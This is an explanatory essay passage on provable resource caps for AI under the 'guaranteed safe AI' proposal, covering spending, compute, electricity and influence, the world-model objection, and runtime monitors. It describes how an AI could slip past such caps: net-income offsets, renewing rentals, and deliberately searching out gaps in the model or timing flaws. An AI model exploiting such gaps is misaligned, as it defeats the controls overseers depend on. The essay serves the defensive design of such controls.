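Money is the easiest of these resources to cap because it has an exact unit, and the payer and payee both keep records that an auditor can compare. The main choice is whether income offsets spending. Under a $1,000 cap on net spending, an AI that earns $9,000 by trading or selling things can spend $10,000. A cap on gross spending avoids this.

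A cap on spending limits computing only loosely. At $2.50 an hour, $1,000 buys 400 processor-hours. If the price halves, it buys 800, and a newer processor may do several times as much work in an hour. A cap on processor-hours is unaffected by price but still allows more computing on faster processors. A cap on tokens is similarly loose, because a large model uses more computing per token than a small one.

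Electricity use can be measured without relying on software reports, because a meter records everything drawn on its circuit, including by programs that nobody authorized. The invariant is the same as for the rentals. Suppose a machine draws at most 8 kilowatts, takes up to 15 minutes to shut down, and may use 200 kilowatt-hours. It can use 2 kilowatt-hours while shutting down, so the shutdown has to begin by the time it has used 198 kilowatt-hours. For a cap on *power*, meaning the rate of use, a circuit breaker may be enough. But a company that rents machines in someone else's data center usually cannot read the meter, and a meter shared by several customers does not show how much one AI used.

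The proof of the rental cap works because a charge moves a fixed amount from *C* to *S*, so their sum does not change. Influence does not follow any such rule. If an AI persuades one person, who persuades ten others, its influence grows without another action by the AI and without using up any balance. Engineers can cap something countable, such as 100 emails a day, and prove that the software enforces the cap, but one email to a finance minister could matter more than 10,000 advertisements. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this difficulty with vague concepts such as harm, and suggest that easier substitutes are often available. A substitute is useful only where it tracks the thing people care about, and no proof about the email counter can establish that it does.

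### The wider dispute over proof

A common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model well enough, so a proof about the model reveals little about what an AI will do. The rental example supports this objection on a small scale, because the arithmetic was right but the assumption that a one-day rental ends after a day was wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

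(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives 90%, and one in 1,000 gives 37%. The formula also requires *ε* to cover the steps the AI chooses. An AI that looks for gaps in the model will take the steps where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured on ordinary behavior could be far too low. Dalrymple and colleagues find the same weakness in testing.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is a reasonable argument that accurate models are possible, but it does not show that people could understand and audit one before the AI is in use.

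Their most convincing reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A tester who rented two machines and checked the bill after one day would have seen $960 and passed the check. An engineer trying to prove that the cap holds has to supply a worst-case cost for each rental, and discovers that a rental that keeps renewing has no maximum cost.

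A more practical objection is that proof adds little to a simple program. Khan's results support this for a single agent. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates never exceeded the cap in 30 runs. The Rust version did better only when several agents shared a budget and the programmer forgot the lock. A company with one agent and a prepaid account should probably focus on finding stray passwords instead. Proof is more useful when many agents share a total, or when an agent might deliberately search for the rare timing that defeats the check.

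Critics can also argue that a cap addresses the wrong danger, since an AI with a $5 budget could still delete a database or publish a false statement about a company. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can agree, because their proposal includes specification levels well above the one where a cap belongs. A cap limits dangers that involve heavy spending, such as a runaway loop or an AI that rents thousands of processors. Other dangers require separate limits on which actions the AI may take.

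In the plan, Ammann accepts part of the critics' case. As AI systems take over writing proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. ARIA is funding tools to help with the auditing, and monitors that compare events with the model's predictions. A monitor for the rental cap could simply compare the ledger with the cloud company's bill every hour, and it would find a $40 difference one hour into day two.
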